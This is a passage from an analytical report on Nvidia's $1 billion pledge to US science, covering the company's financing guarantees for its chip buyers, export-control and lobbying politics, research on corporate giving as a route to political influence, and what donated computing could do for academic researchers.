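Nvidia's quantum spending is perhaps a cheap bet. If useful quantum computers arrive, each may need a row of Nvidia's machines beside it. If they eventually take over some of the work that GPUs do now, Nvidia will at least have a share in the replacement.

### Cloud providers and the financing dispute

Support for cloud providers that serve government is the part of the pledge that could lead most directly to sales. Suppose Nvidia gives a provider $50 million, and the provider then buys $200 million of chips that it could not otherwise have afforded. Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $150 million on the chips, or $100 million after subtracting its support. Each dollar of support pays for itself if it leads to $1.34 of new purchases.

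Nvidia already does this on a much larger scale. It has helped AI start-ups borrow money for its chips, according to Estrada's *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). By August it held $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and in the cloud companies that buy from it, by Tunguz's account. It also guarantees up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia has to pay only if a partner defaults, and by 25 October it had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

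Up to $105 billion of the guarantees relates to a single site, a data-centre campus in Ohio that its developer, SB Energy, will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. Jon Peddie Research quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, saying the campus will be "exclusively hosting Nvidia infrastructure", with limited exceptions. The guarantee thus seems to secure Nvidia a very large customer's site with almost no room for rivals' chips.

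Critics object that the money returns to Nvidia when the buyers it supports purchase its products. Kathryn Harrigan, who teaches corporate strategy at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that Nvidia's support for its buyers makes it harder to judge how much demand there would be without it.

An example shows why this matters. Nvidia pays $100 million for shares in a young cloud company, which spends the $100 million on Nvidia's chips. The chips cost about $25 million to make, so Nvidia could report $75 million of gross profit and an asset worth $100 million. If the cloud company finds enough customers, everyone gains. If it fails, Nvidia writes off the $100 million of shares, and over the whole episode it has lost $25 million, just what it would have lost by giving the chips away. The earlier $75 million profit was never real, but investors may have paid more for Nvidia's own shares because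 of it. (Accounting rules limit this. A company that pays a customer generally has to subtract the payment from its revenue unless it gets something of separate value in return, and shares can count as such.)

Guarantees are riskier than this, because Nvidia could owe landlords and lenders far more than it cost to make the chips. In the late 1990s, Lucent lent heavily to young telephone companies so they could buy its equipment. By 2000 its loans and guarantees came to about $8 billion. Many of those customers went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the money and the future orders.

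Nvidia shows some signs of strain. Its customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 in the previous quarter, Tunguz found. Last spring, Kress reportedly questioned within the company how it chose the borrowers it backed and how it valued the guarantees. After reports of the OpenAI guarantees in July, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to a fund manager quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. In November, newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, was investigating the company's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, and its precise focus is unclear.

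Nvidia's defenders have reasonable answers. Suppliers have long financed their customers, and carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do it routinely. Kress attributed the slower payments to longer terms for certain customers with good credit ratings, which is less worrying than late payment by weak ones. She told investors on 17 November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. Nvidia is also far richer than Lucent was. Nvidia's net income for a single quarter is more than half its maximum exposure under the guarantees.

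The sales figures give some support to each side. Fortune (2026) reported in August that about half of Nvidia's data-centre business came from customers beyond the largest cloud companies, and these customers are the most likely to need help with financing. Tunguz found that they had also supplied most of that quarter's growth. But the pattern seems to have reversed in the quarter to October, when purchases by the largest cloud companies rose from roughly $49 billion to $60.1 billion, accounting for about 60% of the growth. Those companies can mostly pay without help. Demand for Nvidia's chips therefore doesn't seem to depend mainly on Nvidia's own money, although some of it may.

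The science pledge can't add much to this problem. Even if all $1 billion went to cloud providers, it would be less than 1% of the maximum under the guarantees. But the pledge is harder to describe as a commitment to science if recipients are expected to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could settle the matter by publishing the terms. They would show whether a provider must give scientists a fixed number of computing hours on whatever hardware it likes, which is support for research, or gets a discount on its next purchase, which is an ordinary sales incentive.

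### Is the sum too small to be commercial?

One objection is that $200 million a year, about 0.04% of Nvidia's revenue at the current rate, is too little for the company to care about. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in one quarter, 28 times the whole five-year pledge. On this view, executives of a company with sales this large would not design a gift to universities to sell a few more chips.

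The comparison is true, but a small cost needs only a small return. If the pledge costs $50.4 million a year, it pays for itself by raising data-centre sales by about 0.016%. At $200 million a year, the required increase is about 0.06%. Companies regularly spend money on marketing that has effects of that size.

The pledge is too small for anyone to check whether it pays off commercially. Nvidia's revenue changes by billions of dollars from quarter to quarter, so its accounts would look the same whether the $67 million a year turned out to be an excellent investment or a complete loss.

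The size of the pledge also counts a little against the stronger versions of the commercial argument. If gifts to universities reliably returned several times their cost, Nvidia would have good reason to give 50 times as much, and it could afford to. Perhaps it thinks the returns fall quickly because most scientists who want to use its chips already do. Or perhaps sales are only one of its motives.

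### AMD's half-sized pledge

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, promised $500 million at the same summit, half of Nvidia's pledge. If the pledges were mainly a way to win customers, one might expect a wider gap, given Nvidia's dominance.

Relative to its size, however, AMD promised far more. Its pledge is about 1.4% of its 2025 revenue of about $35 billion, while Nvidia's is about 0.5% of its revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. AMD also has a lower gross margin, of about 50%. If both companies gave only hardware and valued it at their normal selling prices, AMD's $500 million of hardware would cost about as much to make ($250 million) as Nvidia's $1 billion ($252 million).

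This is fairly consistent with a commercial motive. A challenger has to persuade scientists to rewrite programs that already work, and giving them free machines is one way to make the effort worthwhile. The market leader only has to keep them from feeling a need to switch. If the two companies' gifts mostly cancel out, neither will gain much market share, but each would have risked losing some by giving nothing.

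Lock-in explains the other nine donors' gifts less well. Micron's memory chips work in both Nvidia's and AMD's machines, and no student learns to program on them, so Micron can hardly expect its $50 million to lock in scientists. Yet it gave as much as Amazon Web Services, which has a much clearer commercial reason. Lock-in might explain why Nvidia and AMD would give to American science, but not why eleven companies with such different products all announced their gifts on the same day at the White House.

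## What can Nvidia gain politically?

The US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, which tariffs apply to them and whether the company's conduct breaks competition law. Several of these decisions can be worth more to Nvidia than its $1 billion pledge. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 alone, it sold $2.4 billion of specially licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia therefore has good reason to seek the government's goodwill, whatever its other motives for the pledge.

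### The decisions that matter most

The table shows where the main decisions stood in early December 2026. A dash means there is no good public figure.

| Decision | State | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the H200 chip to China | US licenses them case by case; Nvidia has stopped shipping | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter |
| Payment to the US on those sales | 25%, collected as a tariff | About $0.6 billion on the same sales |
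| Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Licence needed under a rule of 19 November | $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled |
| Tariffs on chips for US data centres | Exempt under the terms of January 2026 | – |
| Bills on chip sales and tracking | Three that Nvidia has lobbied on | – |
| Chinese competition case | Preliminary finding against Nvidia | Fine of up to 10% of a year's sales |
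| US and European competition inquiries | Requests for information | – |

Export controls, the US rules on which chips may go to which countries, have changed the most. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the requirement to one of these, the H20. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its filing. Three months later the administration reversed its decision, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. But the big Chinese orders never came, and TrendForce puts H20 sales in the autumn quarter at $50 million.

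In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money as an import tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, pays the 25%, and sends them on to China.

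If the tariff applied to the full sale price, Nvidia paid about $600 million on its $2.4 billion of sales. At its average gross margin, it would have kept about $1.2 billion after the tariff, more than the pledge could cost it over five years. In its August outlook for the quarter, Nvidia had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing has restricted imports because it wants China to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them in. Looser American rules would therefore help Nvidia little unless Beijing also changed its policy.

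The November rule concerns chips that never enter China. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 of Nvidia's best GPUs in a Malaysian data centre. Until 19 November, the rental usually needed no licence because nobody had exported the chips to China. The Commerce Department now treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, and cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut the customer off, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The $12.58 billion in the table is the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of cloud companies' lost or delayed business. Nvidia's loss is probably smaller, since cloud companies spend only part of their revenue on chips and may find other customers for them.

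### Tariffs, bills and competition cases

Tariffs could matter more than China, because most of Nvidia's customers are American and TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. When Trump introduced the 25% chip tariff in January 2026, he exempted chips for American data centres but left open the possibility of broader tariffs. A 25% tariff on $10 billion of imported chips would cost $2.5 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre business brings in more than that about every ten days. Nvidia could pass some of the cost on to customers.

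Nvidia (2026) named three bills on chip exports in its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location verification, which would make smuggling harder. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block particular chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over rented chips, which would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. It is unclear how far any of these bills will get before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

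Competition authorities are a slower threat. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked it for information, including about how it allocates scarce chips among customers. The US Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia in 2024, but it is unclear how active its inquiry remains. The Federal Trade Commission, the other main US competition agency, cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in the chip maker Intel in December 2025, a few months after the US government bought about a tenth of Intel.

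China's regulator has gone further than the others. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law over its 2020 purchase of the network-equipment maker Mellanox. The case partly concerns Nvidia's sale of degraded products to China to comply with American export controls, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's annual report. The law allows fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. The fine would be $171 million to $1.7 billion if it were based on Nvidia's $17.1 billion of sales in China and Hong Kong in its 2025 financial year. Goodwill in Washington would not settle the case directly, but an American president could raise it in trade talks.

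### Huang's two years in Washington

Huang had little to do with Washington before Trump's second term. In October 2025 he told an audience there that he had come "to be in service of the president", according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence. Nvidia donated to Trump's inaugural fund, and Huang contributed to the new White House ballroom and travelled with Trump to the Middle East and Britain. Huang also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Kratsios, the official responsible for the October science summit, co-chairs the council, so he already had a formal reason to hear from Huang.

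In April 2025 Nvidia made a much larger promise than the science pledge, saying that it and its partners would build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States within four years. It has since begun making Blackwell chips in Arizona. The $500 billion is the value of the equipment, most of which Nvidia and its partners will sell, so it is closer to a production target than a donation. But the plan fits Trump's wish to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

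On 29 September 2026, Huang and other technology leaders signed the accord on "Super Intelligence" after a White House summit for executives. It is unclear what the accord requires Nvidia to do in practice, and because it is voluntary, a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

Nvidia increased its federal lobbying spending from about $640,000 in 2024 to $4.97 million in 2025, according to official disclosures. It spent another $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.25 million in the second, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's spending is modest for the industry, at about 6% of the $41.8 million that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent in the first half of the year (Issue One, 2026). In the third quarter, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent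 about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

Nvidia's report for the first quarter also shows that it lobbied the Department of Energy and Kratsios's office about AI, quantum computing and energy, the main subjects of the science pledge. It lobbied Kratsios's office about export controls too. That office does not issue export licences, but goodwill there from a gift to science could plausibly help Nvidia on China. Four of the five lobbyists named in the report had worked in government.

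CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. However, Nvidia's $4.97 million and the association's $1.82 million for 2025 add up to only $6.79 million, and these totals include lobbying on all subjects. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the other $3.7 million in the filings.

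Nvidia also formed a political action committee (PAC) in August 2026, as Lee (2026) reports in *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*. A corporate PAC collects voluntary contributions from employees and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*, Nvidia told staff that decisions in Congress over the next few years could substantially affect the AI industry.

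The science pledge comes to $200 million a year, 40 times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. That ratio overstates how political the pledge is, because most of the value should go to scientists.

### How a gift to science could influence policy

A gift could help Nvidia politically without anyone making a deal. It gives Huang another reason to meet officials, and an agency's staff may respond more readily to a company that is helping the agency meet its goals. Officials who have announced the gift as their own success also have some reason to avoid a public quarrel with the donor.

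Universities could become political allies for Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia gives a large state university $20 million of computing, and Congress then considers a bill that would raise the price of chips or slow their delivery. The university's president might well write to the local representative that the bill would harm research. The letter would be sincere and more persuasive than one from Nvidia.

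The gift also strengthens Nvidia's public image as a national asset. In a post about a joint appearance with energy secretary Chris Wright, Nvidia calls the Genesis Mission "NVIDIA's AI-for-science initiative" in one sentence and the department's effort in another. If voters and officials come to see a company as part of the national research system, they will tend to see measures against it as harmful to the country. Trump already talks this way. On 29 November he compared Huang to the baseball player Babe Ruth and said "we want Babe Ruth on our side", according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026).

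The effect would not need to be large. In August 2025 Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year for Nvidia if it could sell competitive products there. With a gross margin of 74.8% and a 25% payment to the government, full access would be worth:

(0.748 − 0.25) × $50 billion = $24.9 billion a year

If Beijing were certain to allow the sales, a pledge costing Nvidia $200 million a year would pay for itself by raising the chance of full access by 0.8 percentage points. If the pledge costs only $50.4 million a year, the cost of making $200 million of chips, 0.2 points would be enough. If there is only a 10% chance that Beijing would allow the sales, the required increases are ten times as large, at 8 and 2 points. It is much harder to believe that a gift to universities could raise the chance of full access by 8 points.

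### Research on giving as influence

Economists have found fairly good evidence that some corporate charity follows political interests. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) studied grants from the charitable foundations of large American corporations from 1998 to 2015. When a member of Congress joined a committee that handled issues on which a company lobbied, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The comparison follows the same foundation and the same district over time, so the increase can't be explained simply by some districts having more good charities.

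Two other patterns supported this. When a member left Congress, grants to their district fell for a while. And a charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a corporate foundation, after the researchers allowed for differences such as size and field. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which was about two and a half times what corporate PACs gave and 35% of what companies spent on federal lobbying.

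If 6.3% of Nvidia's pledge were political, that share would be $12.6 million a year, two and a half times its 2025 lobbying budget. This is only an illustration, because an average across thousands of grants is a poor guide to a single gift. The study also shows where companies send money, but not that politicians do anything for them in return.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by much the same group, examined public comments on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were more similar to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's grantees also commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments.

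That last pattern is the best evidence that grants can affect policy, but it does not come from an experiment. A company may fund groups that already agree with it, and the same good argument can persuade both a non-profit and a regulator. Still, the finding suggests how Nvidia's gifts could affect policy, because a regulator may treat a university's comment as independent without knowing who paid for its computers.

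In an experiment reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political group sought meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group's members had all donated to campaigns, but it told only some offices this, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment tested campaign donations rather than gifts to science, and Huang can already reach the president.

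Evidence on decisions is mixed. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. Officials who decide on a single company's request have more freedom than members of Congress, whose votes are public and subject to many other influences.

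Tariff exemptions in Trump's first term offer a closer parallel, because officials judged requests one at a time, as they do for export licences. Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined 7,015 requests for exemption from tariffs on Chinese goods, of which officials approved about 15%. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's giving to Republicans, a large but not extreme difference, went with a chance of approval about four percentage points higher, while giving to Democrats went with a lower chance. This study is not an experiment either.

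None of this research covers a pledge like Nvidia's, which the company announced with the president's staff in front of the press. The grants in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* worked partly because few voters knew about them. Once Nvidia names its recipients, though, researchers could use the same method to check whether the computing goes disproportionately to the districts and states of members of Congress whose committees handle chip exports.

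### Gifts and decisions since 2025

Nvidia's earlier gestures and the decisions that came near them in time show no simple pattern.

| Date | Nvidia or Huang | Administration |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago; $500 billion manufacturing promise | Requires licences for the H20 |
| May 2025 | Huang joins Trump in the Middle East | Allows chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |
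| July–August 2025 | Huang meets Trump | Allows H20 sales, then asks for 15% |
| Late 2025 | Ballroom donation; months of lobbying | Allows H200 sales for 25% |
| October–November 2026 | $1 billion science pledge | Restricts remote access to chips |

The dinner shows the risk of inferring influence from timing. Huang paid $1 million to attend, according to the Revolving Door Project. On 9 April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner, and many readers concluded that the money had worked. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence for the chip.

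The H200 decision is stronger evidence of influence. AsiaOne reports that it followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that China should stay reliant on American technology. But the decision also followed a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, where chips were one of many subjects, and it brought the government a quarter of the revenue. The lobbying and the favourable decision are both on record, but there is no comparable evidence that a donation made the difference.

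The most important export decision since the science pledge went against Nvidia. The remote-access rule came six weeks after the announcement.

A scandal makes this a poor test of the pledge. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Some reports linked the executive to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation, and US intelligence agencies have made no official determination. On 16 November, Stuttaford (2026) counted the proposed limits on remote access among the scandal's consequences and called them "good (and overdue) news" in *Nvidia*, a commentary for the conservative magazine *National Review*. Without the pledge, the proposed limits might have been stricter or the same.

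The administration did help Huang himself. On 17 November Nvidia's board had no plans to bring him back, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia posts $115.8 billion revenue in first quarter since Huang resignation* (2026), but it reinstated him 11 days after his resignation. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that during that time Trump called Huang twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. This support probably mattered a great deal to Huang, but two years of friendly relations are a likelier explanation for it than a pledge made a month earlier.

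Nvidia could also have received favours that nobody outside government has noticed. The Commerce Department doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual export licences, and a competition authority can stop pursuing a case without announcing it.

### Criticism from both parties

The pledge has not protected Nvidia in Congress. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accusing Huang of raising profits for years "by putting America's national security at risk" and asking why the government let him.

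Other Republicans were just as harsh. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska called for subpoenas for Nvidia's board. The committee authorised a subpoena for commerce secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls.

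Issue One notes that Republican lawmakers, conservative think tanks and commentators such as Steve Bannon have attacked the administration for letting technology billionaires curry favour. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the industry courting Trump with record spending, White House visits and flattery. The science pledge fits that description fairly well, though these criticisms predate the pledge and concern the industry in general.

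Nvidia has responded to the pressure with concessions. On 30 November it announced that the specialised cloud companies that rent out its chips would have to verify users' identity and location. It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit the types and number of chips sent to countries of concern. Stepansky calls this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for looser limits. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia was publicly supporting export limits less than two months after its gift, whether or not it had expected the gift to bring looser rules.

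### Why eleven companies gave

Nvidia says it gives because it cares about science and the country. Ian Buck, who runs its supercomputing business, said at an appearance with Wright that the company was "100% committed and invested in Genesis". Much of Nvidia's work with the national laboratories began before Trump's presidency. But the company could also value being thanked at the White House.

The number of donors is evidence against a special bargain over chips for China. The administration sought help from industry as a whole, and dozens of outside organisations had joined the Genesis Mission Consortium by July. AMD would also gain from looser export rules, but Anthropic wants stricter ones. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic still pledged $150 million at the same summit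 as Nvidia, so a gift to the programme isn't a reliable sign of a company's position on export rules.

All eleven companies could still have had political reasons to give. Each depends on Washington for things such as contracts, permits for data centres or the rules for AI models, and none would want to be conspicuously absent when the president thanks the industry. In that case the gifts are more like an entry fee than a bribe. They don't buy much protection, however. Microsoft pledged $60 million in July, and the October summit honoured its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Constantin reports that hours earlier the administration, alleging fraud, had suspended the company from a programme that lets employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency.

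## What do researchers gain, and what do they risk?

Many academic scientists need more computing than they have. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher had access to about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. This appears to be the survey in *$100K or 100 Days*, by Khandelwal and colleagues, which had only 50 respondents, so the figures are rough. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university.

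A fixed gift of computing can't close that gap. The computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months. If that continued for the five years of Nvidia's pledge, it would grow about 4,100-fold. But most scientists don't need to keep up. A biologist who trains a model on microscope images may need 40 GPUs rather than four, but would have little use for 100,000.

It is less clear how much better research gets with more computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) links greater computing power to more papers and citations, but also finds highly cited papers from groups with modest machines. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers research on language processing, and its title states its main finding. In an earlier survey of AI researchers by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University,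 most academics did not name computing as a major reason they might leave for industry. More wanted grants than computing, though heavy users of computing worried more about getting enough of it.

### The national pool of computing

The main public effort to ease the shortage is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which federal agencies and companies lend computing, data and AI models to researchers. The NSF launched it as a pilot in 2024 and says it has since supported more than 800 projects, with over 25 private partners.

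Demand for the NAIRR Pilot has exceeded supply. Undated slides from the program list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, so at least four in ten requests had not led to a project when the slides were made. Some of those were probably still under review, and the count leaves out researchers who never applied.

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimates that AI projects could use the pilot's machines for about 3.3 million hours. With its 100,000 GPUs, Solstice would supply that many GPU-hours in 33 hours. (The comparison is loose, because the pilot's hours come from very different machines.)

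Nvidia was already a large donor to this pool. According to Nvidia, it gave $30 million to the pilot and, as of 2025, had invested $125 million in higher education and academic research over five years. The new pledge is eight times the $125 million over the same length of time, though part of it will go to quantum computing and cloud providers. It is also large compared with public spending of the same kind. The NSF office that pays for shared research computing had $249 million in its 2025 financial year, not counting its largest supercomputer project, according to the NSF (2026).

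NAIRR will probably keep needing donors. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026), but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this money can't pay for research or new machines. In 2025, FedScoop reported that bills to write NAIRR into law had not passed. The number of researchers who need shared computing and the price of hardware are rising faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*.

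### What $1 million of credits buys

Suppose a university group receives $1 million in computing credits. In 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave listed a server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies then relied on, at $49.24 an hour. That is about $6.16 per GPU, so the group would get:

$1,000,000 ÷ $6.16 = about 162,000 GPU-hours

That is enough to run 64 GPUs for three and a half months. Prices differ widely between providers and may have changed a lot since. At $3 an hour the group would get 333,000 hours, and at $10 only 100,000.

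For many sciences, this is a lot of computing. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, on 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for about 20 days, or 123,000 GPU-hours. The credits would cover training a model of that size on faster chips, with some hours left for trial runs.

The 162,000 H100 hours go less far with language models. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. An H100 performs about 400 trillion calculations a second in practice, so the hours provide about 2.3 × 10²³ calculations. That is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters once on 5.5 trillion tokens, with nothing left for failed runs. It is also about 1% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

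When the credits end, the group keeps its results but has no computer on which to continue the work. It can apply to ACCESS, an NSF programme that allocates time on academic supercomputers. Most applicants get approval in under 24 hours (ACCESS, 2026), but the largest projects need a ten-page proposal and a panel review. The Department of Energy also accepts proposals for up to three years of supercomputer time (Granted AI, *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, 2026). Either way, the group may have to adapt its programs and move its data. Some cloud companies charge for copying data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, copying 200 terabytes would cost $10,000. A doctoral student with a year left might reasonably drop the project rather than move it.

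Hardware would last longer. If eight-GPU servers cost $300,000 each, a university could buy three with $1 million. Their 24 GPUs would supply about 1.05 million GPU-hours if they ran constantly for five years, more than six times as many as the credits. The university would have to pay for electricity, cooling and technicians, and it would rarely keep every chip busy, so the real advantage is smaller. Still, a research group should probably prefer the servers if its university can house them.

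### The Allen Institute award

The closest precedent for the university part of the pledge is the August 2025 award to the Allen Institute for AI. The award funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year project to build open models that work with several kinds of scientific data, such as text and images. The NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, according to AllMind's *NSF and NVIDIA partner to develop open AI models for U.S. science*.

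Nvidia's share includes servers with its B300 chips and a licence for its business software. If all $77 million were hardware valued at normal selling prices, Nvidia would have spent about $19 million making it, at its current gross margin. Taxpayers would then be bearing about four-fifths of the real cost, although the partnership looks equal. The institute still gets machines it would otherwise have had to buy at roughly full price.

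"Open" here usually means that the institute publishes a model's training data and code as well as its parameters. A chemist can therefore check whether the model solved a problem or the answer was already in its training data, which is usually impossible with a company's closed model. The administration also liked this openness. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work", referring to Trump's 2025 AI policy, which favours open American models.

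In November 2025 the institute released Olmo 3, a family of fully open language models. The release is decent evidence that the institute can deliver, but weaker evidence that the award made a difference, because the institute had been releasing Olmo models since early 2024. It is unclear how much of Olmo 3 the award paid for, or whether any scientific discovery has yet depended on an OMAI model. The project is only 16 months old, so this uncertainty doesn't count heavily against it.

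The arrangement also has good safeguards. The NSF chose the project through its programme for research infrastructure, a non-profit runs it, and anyone can run the resulting models on AMD's chips. Nvidia could adopt the same safeguards for its new pledge, but nothing in the announcement commits it to do so.

### Regional hubs

Universities can also pool their own money and share machines. Georgia's $1 billion commitment comes from two Atlanta universities, with about $600 million from Emory and more than $575 million from Georgia Tech, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Emory had already spent nearly half of its share on recruiting and keeping staff when the White House announced the commitment.

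The most useful part for outside researchers is Nexus, a new supercomputer that Georgia Tech built with NSF support and in partnership with the University of Illinois. It opened in October to researchers across the country (Georgia Tech, 2026). When the NSF awarded $20 million for the machine in 2025, the plan was for Georgia Tech to keep no more than 10% of the capacity for its own campus, which is a much clearer promise to outside scientists than a sum in credits.

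The 15 founding universities of the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, from Texas to South Carolina, have "approximately $1 billion already collectively invested", according to Albertson (2026) in *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research*. That billion covers past spending and is separate from Georgia's, since neither Emory nor Georgia Tech is a founder. The founders are mostly large research universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at universities in the top category for research activity already used about three-quarters of the time on shared national machines from 2014 to 2023. Smaller colleges will gain only if the consortium lets them in.

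The NSF has a programme aimed more directly at uneven access. It says it will spend $100 million on up to ten state or regional hubs. The money will pay for coordination, specialist staff and training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropies supply the computers. Nvidia and AMD intend to help, but it is unclear whether Nvidia will count that help towards its $1 billion.

Nvidia presents the University of Florida as the model for these hubs. In 2020 the company and its co-founder Chris Malachowsky, a graduate of the university, gave it $50 million in cash, equipment and services for an AI programme. All of the state's public universities got access to the new computer. Nvidia says the university has since grown to more than 300 AI-focused faculty, and puts its AI research awards at over $511 million. But the awards total starts in 2017, three years before the gift, and AI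 funding grew quickly almost everywhere in that period, so the total doesn't show how much research the gift caused.

### Research that suits the chips

Scientists tend to study questions their equipment handles well. In her 2020 paper "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, made slow progress for decades, partly because the computers of the time ran them badly.

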